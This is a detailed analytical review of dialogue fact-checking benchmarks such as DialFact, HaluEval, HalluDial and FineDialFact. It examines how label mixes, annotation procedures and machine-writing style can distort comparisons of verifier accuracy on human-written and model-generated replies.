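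The first version of the paper, from 2021, has slightly different figures. It puts all 1,393 personal replies in the generated half, which fits the instructions better, since the writers were supposed to include a fact. The number of replies with each of the three main labels is the same in both versions.

The two halves have very different mixtures of labels. Nearly half of the written replies are REFUTED, compared with fewer than one in five of the generated ones, and 94% of the personal replies are generated. Whether a person or a machine wrote a reply is therefore a clue to its label. A program that could only tell written replies from generated ones would be right 45% of the time if it answered REFUTED for every written reply and NEI for every generated one, compared with 33% if it always gave the same answer.

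The mixture also complicates comparisons between the halves. A verifier that tends to answer REFUTED will score higher on the written half, regardless of who wrote the replies. Detecting this requires scores for each label within each half, rather than a single accuracy figure per half.

### How often the labellers agreed

To measure agreement, Gupta and colleagues collected two extra rounds of labels for about a tenth of the data. Alpha was 0.68 for the human-written replies and 0.58 for the generated ones (0.55 in the first version of the paper).

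The procedure explains at least some of the gap, so it doesn't follow that machine-made replies are inherently harder to judge. A written reply stayed in the dataset only if a later worker agreed with its intended label, which removed the most disputable ones. The generated replies were included because automatic verifiers gave uncertain results on them, and some replies that are hard for a verifier will be hard for a person too. People writing to an intended label also had a reason to make the case clear, unlike Blenderbot.

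Agreement was even lower, at 0.49, on whether a reply contained a checkable fact. Gupta and colleagues give the example "Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time." Some people will read this as opinion, while others will think it can be checked against sales figures and critics' polls. The disagreement often doesn't affect the final label, because workers usually chose NEI for such replies either way.

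The confusion between REFUTED and NEI, which Gupta and colleagues noticed in their checks, is more damaging. To call a claim refuted, a worker has to find a sentence that contradicts it. If the worker misses that sentence, the reply is labeled NEI.

Some labels are debatable even when the evidence is available. One generated reply says that the origins of Japanese lie in prehistoric times, when many cultures spoke to one another. According to the evidence, little is known about the language's prehistory or when it first appeared in Japan. The official label is REFUTED, though NEI seems at least as reasonable.

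### Checks for telltale words

FEVER's false claims shared certain words, so a verifier could spot many of them without reading the evidence. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained a model on FEVER's claims without the evidence, and it labelled 61.7% of new claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Negation explained much of this. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in REFUTED claims, because workers who had to make a claim false often just negated it.

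Gupta and colleagues looked for similar clues in DialFact with the measure that Schuster and colleagues had used, called local mutual information. For a pair of words *w* and a label *l*, it is

LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) × log( *p*(*l* | *w*) ÷ *p*(*l*) ).

The fraction compares how often the label occurs with the word pair to how often it occurs overall. Multiplying by *p*(*w*, *l*), the frequency of the word pair and label together, keeps rare pairs from dominating. A pair that occurs three times, always in false replies, is a strong clue but helps with only three replies, so its score is low.

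The word pairs with the highest LMI scores for REFUTED replies in DialFact include no obvious negations, and many of the top pairs are the same for every label. When Gupta and colleagues examined the written and generated halves separately, they found that "does not", "did not", "are not" and "only one" were more closely tied to REFUTED in the written half. These pairs had low LMI scores, so they can't account for many of the labels.

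Some of the difference between the halves would exist even if the writers had followed the rule about negation perfectly. The comparison used *p*(*l* | *w*), the share of a phrase's occurrences that are in REFUTED replies. In the test set, REFUTED is more than twice as common in the written half, so even a neutral phrase such as "in the" would be expected to have a higher share there.

Gupta and colleagues also tested a model that saw only the reply, without any evidence. Its accuracy was 33.2%, no better than chance. The figure for FEVER was 61.7%, but the two tests are not equivalent, so the lower score doesn't show that DialFact has fewer quirks for a model to exploit. Schuster and colleagues trained their model on claims made in the same way as the test claims, so it could learn the habits of FEVER's writers. Gupta and colleagues trained theirs on separate synthetic data. They had deliberately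 kept DialFact out of training so that no verifier could learn its quirks, which meant this model couldn't learn them either.

The 33.2% score shows that clues from the synthetic data don't help on DialFact, but DialFact could still have clues of its own. A better check would be to train a reply-only model on DialFact's validation set and score it on the test set. The labels are unevenly mixed in the two halves, which is a reason to expect this model to beat 33%.

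### Why the counts are not error rates

The table's rates of false replies, 19% for models and 49% for people, reflect how Gupta and colleagues built the benchmark, not how often models and people generally say false things. The writers produced so many false replies because the researchers asked for them. The 19% depends just as much on the researchers' choices, including how many replies to negate, what evidence to withhold from Blenderbot, and which four replies to keep. Blenderbot would probably have produced fewer false replies with the correct source sentence and a lower temperature.

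The totals support the same conclusion. The test set has 3,939 SUPPORTED replies, 3,935 REFUTED and 3,935 NEI. Two halves with such different mixtures are unlikely to add up to nearly equal totals by chance. The written half has almost exactly enough extra REFUTED replies to make up for the shortage in the generated half.

The generated half was produced with 2021 tools from altered sentences and unsuitable evidence, then filtered for difficulty and partly edited by people. Paid workers wrote the other half with the facts in front of them and instructions to get them right, get them wrong or go beyond them, so none of them had to be mistaken to write a false reply. The benchmark never ran Blenderbot with both the right source sentence and its normal settings.

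## What verifiers get wrong on each half

Gupta and colleagues tested six small language models as verifiers on DialFact. They supplied the oracle evidence and scored the generated and written halves separately. DNLI was trained on 310,110 pairs of dialogue sentences, labelled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. DECODE was trained to tell contradictory dialogues from consistent ones. VitaminC was trained on FEVER and on pairs of nearly identical Wikipedia sentences, one supporting a claim and the other refuting it. Colloquial was trained on FEVER claims reworded in a chatty style. CorefBert-Colloquial was trained on the same claims but starts from a model designed to track what pronouns refer to. Aug-WoW, which Gupta and colleagues built, is Colloquial with further training on altered Wizard of Wikipedia replies.

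| Verifier | Accuracy, generated (%) | Accuracy, written (%) | Written minus generated | Macro F1, generated (%) | Macro F1, written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug-WoW | 63.9 | 74.2 | +10.3 | 60.7 | 74.0 |
| Colloquial | 61.3 | 64.7 | +3.4 | 56.9 | 64.6 |
| CorefBert-Colloquial | 56.9 | 66.4 | +9.5 | 51.6 | 65.5 |
| VitaminC | 48.9 | 60.8 | +11.9 | 42.1 | 60.3 |
| DECODE | 36.5 | 39.3 | +2.8 | 30.4 | 30.1 |
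| DNLI | 50.9 | 34.8 | −16.1 | 38.4 | 31.0 |

Four of the models do worse on the generated replies than on the human-written ones, though Gupta and colleagues write that all of them do. DNLI does much better on the generated replies. DECODE performs about equally on both, with slightly higher accuracy but slightly lower macro F1 on the human-written replies.

VitaminC's figures are also inconsistent. A verifier's accuracy on the whole test set should equal the average of its accuracy on the two halves, weighted by their sizes. For VitaminC that average is 54.5%, but the published figure for the whole set is 57.6%. At least one of the three accuracy figures must be wrong, so VitaminC's 11.9-point gap is less certain than the others. The weighted average differs from the published figure by less than a point for Aug-WoW and Colloquial, and matches it for the other three verifiers.

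### Whether the filter explains the gap

Gupta and colleagues attribute the gap to their filter, which kept the generated replies on which existing verifiers were least confident. The filter probably did make that half harder, but if it were the main cause, the largest gaps should belong to DNLI, DECODE, VitaminC and Colloquial, which are the same kinds of verifier as the four in the filter. Two of these have small gaps and one has a large gap in the opposite direction, while CorefBert-Colloquial and Aug-WoW, which were not in the filter, have gaps of about 10 points. This comparison isn't conclusive, because CorefBert-Colloquial and Aug-WoW were trained on the same conversational claims as Colloquial and may have low confidence on the same replies.

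Aug-WoW's extra training data consisted of 46,934 wizard replies with their correct evidence (SUPPORTED), 38,895 replies falsified by negation or substitution (REFUTED), and 40,000 examples with unrelated evidence or with replies generated from it (NEI). The false replies came from the same kinds of program that helped produce the generated half of DialFact. Yet Aug-WoW scored 9.5 points higher than Colloquial on the written half and only 2.6 points higher on the generated half.

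One possible reason is that people who are asked to make a sentence false often swap a detail, just as the substitution program does. Another is that the training made the verifier better at spotting REFUTED replies, which are much more common in the written half.

### How the label mix can create a gap

The two halves contain different proportions of each label, which alone can make a verifier's accuracy differ between them. The table below illustrates this with three invented verifiers, each with the same recall on a given label for generated and human-written replies. It lists each verifier's recall on each label and the resulting accuracy on each half.

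| Recall, SUPPORTED | Recall, REFUTED | Recall, NEI | Accuracy, generated half | Accuracy, written half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 65.7% | 60.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 57.7% | 69.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 67.5% | 72.7% |

The first verifier gets 0.9 × 2,446 + 0.5 × 3,778 = 4,090 of the 6,224 generated replies right, or 65.7%. It gets 0.9 × 1,493 + 0.5 × 4,092 = 3,390 of the 5,585 human-written replies right, or 60.7%. Its accuracy is 5 points lower on the human-written replies only because a smaller share of them are SUPPORTED.

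The second verifier is good at REFUTED replies instead, and it scores 11.9 points higher on the written half than on the generated half, a gap as large as any in the real results. The third is a rough stand-in for Aug-WoW, which did worst on NEI replies. This third verifier would score 70.0% on the whole test set, close to Aug-WoW's 69.2%, and the label mix would give it a gap about half as large as Aug-WoW's.

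DNLI's reversed result could come from labelling too many replies SUPPORTED. Always answering SUPPORTED would score 39.3% on the generated half and 26.7% on the written half, a gap in the same direction as DNLI's and most of its size. Gupta and colleagues also merged REFUTED and NEI into "not supported" in one version of the test. DNLI scored 48.1% on it, while always answering "not supported" would have scored 66.6%. Even if DNLI got every SUPPORTED reply wrong, it must also have labelled about 2,190 unsupported replies SUPPORTED to score that low.

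Macro F1 doesn't remove the problem, because precision depends on how common a label is. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of REFUTED replies and wrongly labels 10% of the others REFUTED, whether a person or a model wrote them. On the generated half, where REFUTED is rare, its precision for that label would be 66% and its F1 72%. On the written half, they would be 89% and 84%.

The personal replies, which contain no checkable fact and are almost all in the generated half, allow a partial check on the real verifiers. Gupta and colleagues published accuracy for the whole test set with and without these replies, and the difference implies that Aug-WoW labelled about 65% of them correctly and CorefBert-Colloquial about 41%. Removing them from both halves would shrink CorefBert-Colloquial's accuracy gap between the halves from 9.5 points to just under 6, so they explain a good part of it. They don't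 explain Aug-WoW's gap, which would stay at about 11 points.

### Replies that misled the verifiers

The two halves may also contain different kinds of errors. A worker's reply that moves Elvis Presley's death to 1988 contradicts the evidence on one clear point, while a model's reply that calls cod a large fruit with fleshy petals is false but has little connection to the evidence. Human labellers agreed less often about the generated replies, which suggests that more of them are ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and either problem would lower a verifier's score.

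Gupta and colleagues published four examples with the labels from all six verifiers. In the first, someone asks what the other sport in biathlon is. The generated reply says biathlon combines the two sports into one event, the cross country ski race. According to the evidence, biathlon combines cross-country skiing with rifle shooting, so the correct label is REFUTED. DNLI, Colloquial and CorefBert-Colloquial labeled it SUPPORTED, probably because the reply shares so many words with the evidence. Only DECODE and Aug-WoW labeled it correctly.

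The second reply, also generated, claims that cheerleaders must be paid a lot because the point of cheerleading is to show off their skills. The evidence gives only an estimate of 1.5 million participants in all-star cheerleading in the United States. The correct label is NEI, but DNLI, VitaminC and Colloquial chose SUPPORTED and DECODE chose REFUTED. Again, several of them seem to have treated the evidence as conclusive because it shared a subject with the reply.

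The third is the generated reply about the prehistoric origins of Japanese. None of the six verifiers gave the official answer, REFUTED. Gupta and colleagues treat this as a failure of reasoning, because the verifier has to infer that nobody can describe the origins of a language whose prehistory is almost unknown. But the official label is debatable, and four of the verifiers answered NEI.

The last example is from the written half. The speaker mentions listening to Them Crooked Vultures, another of Dave Grohl's groups, and adds that it was "not one of his best groups". The evidence confirms that Grohl co-founded the band, so the reply is SUPPORTED. Four verifiers labelled it REFUTED, apparently because they treated the "not" in the opinion as negating the fact. VitaminC labelled it NEI. Only DNLI labelled it correctly, but it had labelled all four examples SUPPORTED.

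These four examples show possible causes, but they were chosen as illustrations, and three of them are generated. Gupta and colleagues don't count how often each kind of mistake occurs in each half. Their results therefore can't confirm that verifiers make more mistakes over chatty asides in human-written replies, or over vague inventions in generated ones, though both are plausible.

### What would isolate the author

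Scoring each label separately within each half would remove the effect of the label mix. The comparison would still be between filtered and unfiltered replies, and between details Blenderbot invented and details workers changed on purpose.

DialFact lacks the matched pairs of replies that researchers would need to isolate the effect of authorship. In each pair, a person and a model would continue the same conversation, with the same evidence, and state the same fact or make the same error. Researchers would not filter the replies by difficulty or tell the labellers who wrote them. They would then count how often a verifier is right about only one reply in a pair. If, in those cases, it was wrong equally often about human and model replies, authorship would make no difference to its accuracy.

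Kim, Kim and colleagues came closer in *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?* (2021) by keeping the facts the same and changing the style. They trained BART, a text-generating model, to turn Wikipedia sentences into remarks like those of the wizards, then had it rewrite each FEVER claim hundreds of times. One claim is that *Kung Fu Panda* was released in theaters in 2006. In one chatty version, the speaker asks whether the other person has watched it and adds that it came out in 2006.

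To keep the meaning intact, Kim and colleagues discarded versions that just copied the claim, lost a name, or, according to a separate model, did not follow from the original. Only about 6% survived. They kept up to three of these per claim, choosing those that were hardest for a classifier to distinguish from real wizards' replies. Three people then checked the SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims in the test set by hand.

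With oracle evidence, a verifier based on CorefBERT labelled 77.5% of the formal claims correctly and 67.7% of the chatty ones. Kim and colleagues had trained the verifier on chatty claims before testing it on them, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the drop. Changes in meaning during rewriting could explain some of it. When people judged a sample against the evidence, they recovered the intended label for 82% of the rewritten claims, compared with 96% of the originals.

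The study also can't separate the effects of style and authorship, because people wrote the formal claims and a model wrote the chatty ones. On a four-point scale of how human each sentence seemed, readers rated the model's rewritten claims higher on average (2.94) than the human-written FEVER claims (2.57). Real wizards' replies scored 3.12. A difference between formal and casual writing could therefore easily be mistaken for a difference between machine and human writing.

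### When the verifier has to find the evidence

The scores for each half all come from tests in which the verifiers were given the right evidence. When Gupta and colleagues used an automatic search of Wikipedia instead, every verifier's accuracy on the whole test set fell.

| Verifier | Oracle evidence (%) | Retrieved evidence (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug-WoW | 69.2 | 51.6 | 17.6 |
| Colloquial | 63.5 | 48.1 | 15.4 |
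| CorefBert-Colloquial | 61.4 | 47.6 | 13.8 |
| VitaminC | 57.6 | 46.2 | 11.4 |
| DNLI | 43.3 | 39.1 | 4.2 |
| DECODE | 37.8 | 35.3 | 2.5 |

Aug-WoW's score drops more when it loses the oracle evidence than when it moves from the written half to the generated half. A version of Aug-WoW built on a larger model scored highest with oracle evidence, at 70.9%, but fell to 45.8% with retrieved evidence. Reading good evidence closely doesn't help much when the evidence retrieved is about something else. Gupta and colleagues didn't split these results by half, so it is unclear whether it is harder to find evidence for human-written or generated replies.

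Casual wording is one source of the difficulty. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a search method that matches words found 90.0% of the needed documents for formal claims and 72.2% for casual ones. Filler words led it to retrieve articles on the band Yes and the novel *There There*. A method that compares meanings fell less, from 84.0% to 79.6%.

### Changing what the verifier receives

Training a verifier on dialogue is one way to handle casual language, but Chamoun and colleagues found that it made verifiers much worse at checking ordinary stand-alone claims. They therefore left the verifier unchanged and modified its input.

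They improved the document search and used each document's relevance to the conversation to help choose sentences from it. They also split each reply into sentences and gave the verifier only the one closest in meaning to the evidence. This would probably remove the opinion in the Dave Grohl reply that misled four verifiers.

These are their accuracies on FEVER and on DialFact, with retrieved evidence. The first four rows use the same underlying verifier.

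| Verifier | FEVER (%) | DialFact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on FEVER and VitaminC | 77.0 | 57.8 |
| Same, with both changes to its input | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Trained further on DialFact | 64.9 | 62.0 |
| Trained further on DialFact, with the new search | 64.9 | 63.6 |
| Aug-WoW | 61.0 | 51.6 |

Changing the input produced about 70% of the improvement that further training did, with no loss on FEVER. Training on DialFact is also a questionable way to raise a DialFact score, because Gupta and colleagues meant the data only for testing. The new search partly shares this problem, since Chamoun and colleagues trained its sentence ranker on DialFact examples.

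Keeping only one sentence is risky when a reply contains both a true sentence and a false one. The true sentence will often be closer to the evidence, so the false one may never reach the verifier. The method also doesn't help with claims phrased as questions, such as one asking whether Ireland isn't somewhere in the north Pacific. Chamoun and colleagues give one DialFact score for each system, so readers can't tell whether the changes helped more with human writing or with generated text.

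In *BiCon-Gate*, Park and Zubiaga instead rewrote the replies to look more like ordinary claims. They expanded contractions, restored punctuation and capital letters, and replaced pronouns with names, so that "He was born in Tupelo" became "Elvis was born in Tupelo". The changes to contractions, punctuation and capitals made almost no difference. With oracle evidence, also replacing pronouns raised macro F1 from 61.1% to 61.9%.

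A wrong replacement can change what a reply claims, so Park and Zubiaga added a check that decides whether to use the rewritten version. It scores each rewrite as

*s* = 0.4*e* + 0.2*m* + 0.4(1 − *c*).

Here *e* measures how far the rewrite and the original (read with its conversation) imply each other, *m* how similar they are in meaning, and *c* how far they contradict each other. The system uses the rewrite if *s* is at least 0.70 and otherwise keeps the original. It used the rewrite for 46.6% of the test replies, and macro F1 rose to 62.9%. When a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-14B, did all the editing in one step without this check, macro F1 fell to 56.9%.

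These scores come from giving the verifier the last two messages of the conversation along with the reply. A simpler change, leaving out the conversation and rewriting nothing, worked slightly better, and Park and Zubiaga got a macro F1 of 63.6% with it. Also using the checked rewrites raised macro F1 to 64.8%, with an accuracy of 65.9%. This verifier had been trained on pairs of sentences, not on dialogue, and the earlier messages seem to have hurt its performance more than they helped.

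Rewriting helped mostly on SUPPORTED replies, where F1 rose from 45.1% to 50.6%. F1 on REFUTED replies was already about 77%. A verifier that does better on REFUTED replies would tend to score higher on the written half of DialFact, which has more of them, though Park and Zubiaga don't report the halves separately.

These 2026 results are from the full DialFact test set, but the verifier is DeBERTa-v3-large, an early-2020s model far smaller than current assistants. Its score of 65.9% is below what Aug-WoW achieved in 2021, and is little evidence of how well a model such as Claude or GPT-6 would do.

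### Fine-tuning that breaks correct answers

An average can also rise while a verifier gets worse on some replies. In *Better Scores, Worse Grounding*, Park and Zubiaga (2026) recorded each verifier's answers before and after fine-tuning to examine this. They tested six verifiers on three sets of cases, one of 315 from DialFact and two of 405 and 483 from FaithDial, for 18 comparisons. All the cases contain pronouns whose meaning is clear from the conversation.

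Macro F1 rose after fine-tuning in all 18 comparisons, but in each one between 3.1% and 12.5% of the audited cases went from right to wrong. In one such case, "it" refers to a diet the speakers have been discussing, while the evidence repeatedly mentions the "Paleolithic diet". The verifier correctly answered REFUTED before fine-tuning but SUPPORTED afterwards, apparently because the reply seemed to fit the diet named in the evidence.

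To see whether this happened generally, Park and Zubiaga hid parts of the evidence and parts of the conversation and measured how much each affected the verifier's confidence in the correct label. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, the evidence mattered more, relative to the conversation, in cases that had gone wrong than in cases that had stayed right. A repeat with a different random seed showed the same pattern in all 18.

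In 11 of the 18 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The comparisons also reuse the same cases and verifiers, so they aren't independent. Park and Zubiaga present the pattern as descriptive and don't claim that relying on the evidence caused the errors.

Some of the losses may not reflect lost skill. Three of the six verifiers had no earlier training in judging whether one text supports another, and their macro F1 on the DialFact cases before fine-tuning was between 16% and 19%, about the score from always giving the same answer. When one of these verifiers goes from right to wrong, its earlier answer may have been right only by chance. The losses are more concerning for the other three, which started between 61% and 68%. One of those, a version of DeBERTa for long texts, gained just 1.3 points overall. Faulty test cases may account for a few more of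 the changes, since a second review confirmed only 319 of the 348 cases it covered.

Park and Zubiaga also tried to repair the answers with their measure. On the DialFact cases, they corrected 17 of the 163 answers that had gone wrong, but even the more careful of two methods spoiled 51 of the 704 that had stayed right. They conclude that the measure is useful for diagnosis but not for repair.

### Checking one claim at a time

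A single label doesn't suit a reply that combines a true statement, a false one and an opinion. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FineDialFact*, therefore split replies into individual facts and labelled each one. They took conversations from two existing collections and had Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and GPT models continue them. They prompted the models for fluent, factually consistent replies, so any errors were not deliberately induced.

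Chen and colleagues then mixed these replies at random with the human-written reference replies from the same collections. They used Llama to split the replies into facts. Two people labelled each fact using Wikipedia passages, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement (kappa) was 0.615 for HybriDialogue, a collection of information-seeking conversations, and 0.633 for OpenDialKG, which covers films, books, sports and music.

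| Label | HybriDialogue | OpenDialKG | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTED | 181 | 200 | 381 |
| REFUTED | 55 | 42 | 97 |
| NEI | 264 | 258 | 522 |
| All facts | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The best verifier was GPT-4o (a 2024 model) with worked examples in its prompt. Its F1 was 0.75 on HybriDialogue and 0.86 on OpenDialKG. In the published version, Chen and colleagues (2026) report 0.74 as the best HybriDialogue result.

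Some of the remaining errors depend on how strict the labels are. One reply puts the capacity of the Stade de France at 80,000, while the figure in the evidence is 80,698. The official label is REFUTED. Qwen3-32B answered SUPPORTED on the grounds that 80,000 was a reasonable approximation, and was marked wrong, although most people would accept that answer in a conversation.

FineDialFact would be promising for comparing how verifiers do on model and human replies, because both kinds of reply come from the same collections and the same people labelled them. However, Chen and colleagues don't report scores or label counts separately for each kind. Even if they did, 97 REFUTED facts would be too few for a precise comparison. If half came from each kind of reply and a verifier caught about 80% of them, the standard error of the difference in detection rates would be about 8 percentage points.

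*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) also divides replies into claims but uses more of the conversation. A model lists the claims in a reply and checks each against the source text and the claims it has already accepted. It sorts the claims it cannot verify into opinions or personal experience, contradictions, claims without evidence, and admissions of not knowing. In the main tests, a reply counted as unverifiable if it contained even one unverified claim of any kind, as the older benchmarks require.

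Lewis and colleagues compared claim-by-claim checking with a single prompt asking a model to judge the whole reply. With GPT-5, the claim-by-claim method raised accuracy from 64.7% to 79.5% on human replies from FaithDial's source conversations. Splitting up the claims was only part of the reason for its advantage. In a test with DeepSeek-V3 on the same data, removing the worked examples from the prompts cut accuracy from 81.7% to 70.2%, and removing the conversation cut it to 77.2%.

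The results are broken down by dataset, not by who wrote the replies, though some datasets contain only human or only generated replies. With the method, GPT-5's accuracy was 87.2% on BEGIN, which contains replies by GPT-2 and T5, and 63.4% on FADE, which contains replies by GPT-2. On human replies it was 79.5%. The datasets also differ in their conversations and labelling rules, and these differences are evidently large enough to hide any effect of who wrote the replies.

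The labels were also a source of error. Three linguistics students relabelled 227 replies claim by claim, with an alpha of 0.832, and disagreed with the original label for 26.4% of them. In most of these cases, they found something unverifiable in a reply that the original labellers had accepted. GPT-5 matched the students' verdicts on 92.5% of replies. That figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the students worked from claims that DeepSeek had already separated out, and so followed much the same procedure as the verifier.

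Splitting replies into claims can also hide errors. In a separate test, Lewis and colleagues used 500 dialogues, half of which contained a reply that contradicted an earlier one. GPT-5 found 86.8% of the contradictions when it looked for them in the whole conversation, but only 15.2% with the claim-by-claim method. For example, a speaker might say that their brother lives out of town and later that he lives in the city. The two claims could be about different brothers if they are read separately. Lewis and colleagues suggest adding a final check of the whole conversation.

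## When a verifier can succeed by recognising machine style

DialFact has both human-written and generated replies under each of its three labels. In some other test sets, people wrote every true reply and a model wrote every false one. A verifier can score well on such a set by telling machine writing from human writing, without checking any facts.

A hypothetical verifier uses only style to tell machine-written replies from human-written ones, and does so without error. It calls every machine-written reply false and every human-written reply true. The table shows its results on two invented test sets of 200 replies each. Set A has the simple design, while set B has equal numbers of replies in all four cells.

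| | True replies | False replies |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by people** | A: 100, B: 50 (verifier right) | A: 0, B: 50 (verifier wrong) |
| **Written by a machine** | A: 0, B: 50 (verifier wrong) | A: 100, B: 50 (verifier right) |

The verifier is right about all 200 replies in set A but only 100 of the 200 in set B, which is no better than guessing. Half the replies in each set are true, so balancing the labels doesn't solve the problem.

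Researchers reading a test set may not notice the difference in style. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on whether a machine wrote a news text and, separately, whether the news was legitimate. The participants couldn't reliably tell machine-written from human-written text, even when the model was small. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples may still learn patterns that readers miss.

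### HaluEval pairs human truths with machine falsehoods

The dialogue part of HaluEval has the same design as set A. Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples from OpenDialKG and used each one's human reply as the true version. They gave ChatGPT this reply, the conversation and some relevant facts, and told it to write a plausible false version by replacing a name or other specific item. The replacement could be very similar to the original (8,330 replies), dissimilar (1,196), or of a different type (474).

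The instructions give an example in which a user asks who directed *The Dark Knight* and what else he has made. The true reply names Christopher Nolan and adds *Insomnia* and *Inception*. The false reply changes only the director's name, to Steven Spielberg.

For each conversation, ChatGPT wrote two false replies, one after receiving the whole instruction at once and the other after receiving it in stages. It was then given both replies in a new prompt and asked for the "best and correct" one. The worked examples in that prompt paired a true reply with a false one and were meant to steer ChatGPT towards the candidate closest to the truth.

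This filter favours convincing content, but it doesn't remove ChatGPT's style, because ChatGPT wrote both candidates. Length may be another clue, because the instructions for question answering and summarisation limit the false version to about five words more than the true one, but the dialogue instructions don't. If ChatGPT had always changed just one name, as in the example, little of its style would remain. The false answers seem easy to spot, at least in the question-answering part, where Marín reports detection rates of 88–97%, compared with 69–78% on human-made errors.

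The models that Li and colleagues tested on the dialogue part of HaluEval were far from perfect at recognising machine style. ChatGPT was the most accurate at 72.40%, while Claude 2 scored 64.73% and GPT-3 scored 50.02%. None of them had been trained on HaluEval, so they had little chance to learn that machine style meant a false reply, whereas a verifier trained on it could learn this.

ChatGPT's mistakes also don't suggest that it judged its own writing more leniently. Li and colleagues count 891 false dialogue replies that it missed. Its accuracy implies about 2,760 mistakes on 10,000 replies, so the other 1,870 or so were true replies that it called false. With about 5,000 replies of each kind, ChatGPT missed roughly 18% of the false replies, which it had written, and wrongly flagged 37% of the true ones, which people had written. Some of the true replies it flagged may have contained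 facts that it didn't know.

### FaithCritic uses human writing for both labels

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues avoided this problem in FaithCritic, the training data for the automatic critic that scored models in the FaithDial experiments. People wrote both the faithful and the unfaithful examples, so a verifier cannot tell them apart by recognising machine text. The roughly 14,000 unfaithful examples are replies by the original wizards. The 20,000 faithful examples combine wizards' replies that the snippet supported with replies that the FaithDial workers had edited.

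A verifier could still learn to recognise the editors' shared habits. For example, the phrase "I'm just your virtual bot" is a strong hint that a reply is faithful.

A result from Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues suggests that a verifier can score well without such hints. A verifier trained on FaithCritic reached 86.5% on that dataset's test examples. The same model reached 81.6% when trained instead on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one follows from the other. The MNLI version wasn't trained on the editors' writing, so it couldn't have learned their habits. The FaithCritic version's extra 4.9 points could come from those habits or from useful practice with dialogue.

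### Filling the empty cells

HalluDial contains true replies by people and both true and false replies by models, but no false replies by people. In its "induced" part, Luo and colleagues combined 18,357 human-written true replies from FaithDial with 36,714 false ones by GPT-4, so a verifier can again tell true from false by style. In the "spontaneous" part, models wrote both the 70,079 true replies and the 21,706 false ones.

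Luo and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did better on the induced part. They suggest this is because spontaneous errors are more diverse and complex, but the difference in style could also have helped the models.

Luo and colleagues then trained their verifier, HalluJudge, on HalluDial and tested it on HaluEval's dialogue part. It scored 82.64%, compared with 76.30% for GPT-3.5-turbo. They take this as evidence that HalluJudge generalises well. However, the true replies in HaluEval also come from people and the false ones from a model, so a verifier that relied partly on style would do well there too. HalluJudge can't have relied on style alone, because its training data included tens of thousands of true replies by models.

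In *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) filled all four cells with news articles instead of dialogue. They started with original articles from Kazakhstani news sites and versions that a model had rewritten to add false or distorted content. They trained two small language models, ReMBERT and mDeBERTa, to tell the originals from the altered versions. These verifiers saw only the article, with no source or other evidence to check it against.

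For the missing cells, they used 290 news items that professional fact-checkers had found false, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rewrite 290 truthful articles without changing any facts. They ran this comparison in Russian. The figures are flag rates, the share of articles that a verifier labelled as hallucinated.

| Articles | ReMBERT | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, true | 0.352 | 0.221 |
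| Human-written, false | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Rewritten by a model, true | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Rewritten by a model, false | 0.986 | 0.893 |

Rewriting the true articles raised ReMBERT's flag rate from 0.352 to 1.000, although the facts were supposed to stay the same. mDeBERTa's rate also rose, but only to 0.586, well below its rate for false rewrites.

A conventional test would have hidden this difference. If it contained equal numbers of true human-written articles and false machine-written ones, ReMBERT would score 82% and mDeBERTa 84%. With equal numbers of true and false articles from both humans and machines, the scores would be 66% and 76%. On the machine-written articles alone, ReMBERT would score 49%, no better than guessing, and mDeBERTa 65%.

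The two verifiers had the same training articles and judged the same rewrites. Both could use machine style as a shortcut, but ReMBERT relied on it much more. Reliance on style therefore depends on the verifier, and researchers can't work it out from the test set's design alone. Any errors that Gemini introduced would have raised both flag rates, so they can't easily explain the gap.

ReMBERT also flagged all the false articles written by people, so it wasn't detecting only machine style. Aristombayeva and colleagues take this as evidence that it responds to truth as well as style. But it may instead have learned what an ordinary article from these news sites looks like and flagged almost everything else. The false items came from different sources and were written in a different register, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Google Translate had also translated 65 of the 290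 from Kazakh into Russian.

These verifiers were given no evidence, so they had to rely on the wording and what they had learned in training. A dialogue verifier that receives the source text can check the reply against it instead of judging style, so the effect may be smaller.

Earlier research on fake news found a similar imbalance. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that detectors had near-perfect accuracy on fake news written by models but did much worse on fake news written by people. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) found that detectors trained only on human-written real and fake news could also detect machine-written fakes, but detectors trained on machine-written fakes did worse on human-written ones. It therefore recommends training on human writing alone.

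Human-written hallucinations can also work in test sets. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) compares human-written and model-written hallucinations for models that handle images and text. Labellers agreed more often about the human-written samples, and these samples still gave a reasonable estimate of how well detectors would do on model output.

### Other surface clues

Using only machine-written replies also prevents a verifier from succeeding by recognising machine style, but leaves other shortcuts. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2022) introduced BEGIN, a benchmark of 12,288 replies by GPT2, T5, DoHA and CTRL. Human annotators labelled each reply as fully supported by the source, not fully supported, or too generic to contain information.

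The study tested eight kinds of automatic metric. Three count words that the reply shares with the source (BLEU, ROUGE-L and F1), and three use neural networks to compare meanings (BERTScore, BARTScore and BLEURT). Q² turns the reply into questions and checks whether the source gives the same answers. The eighth kind is a classifier trained to judge whether one text supports another.

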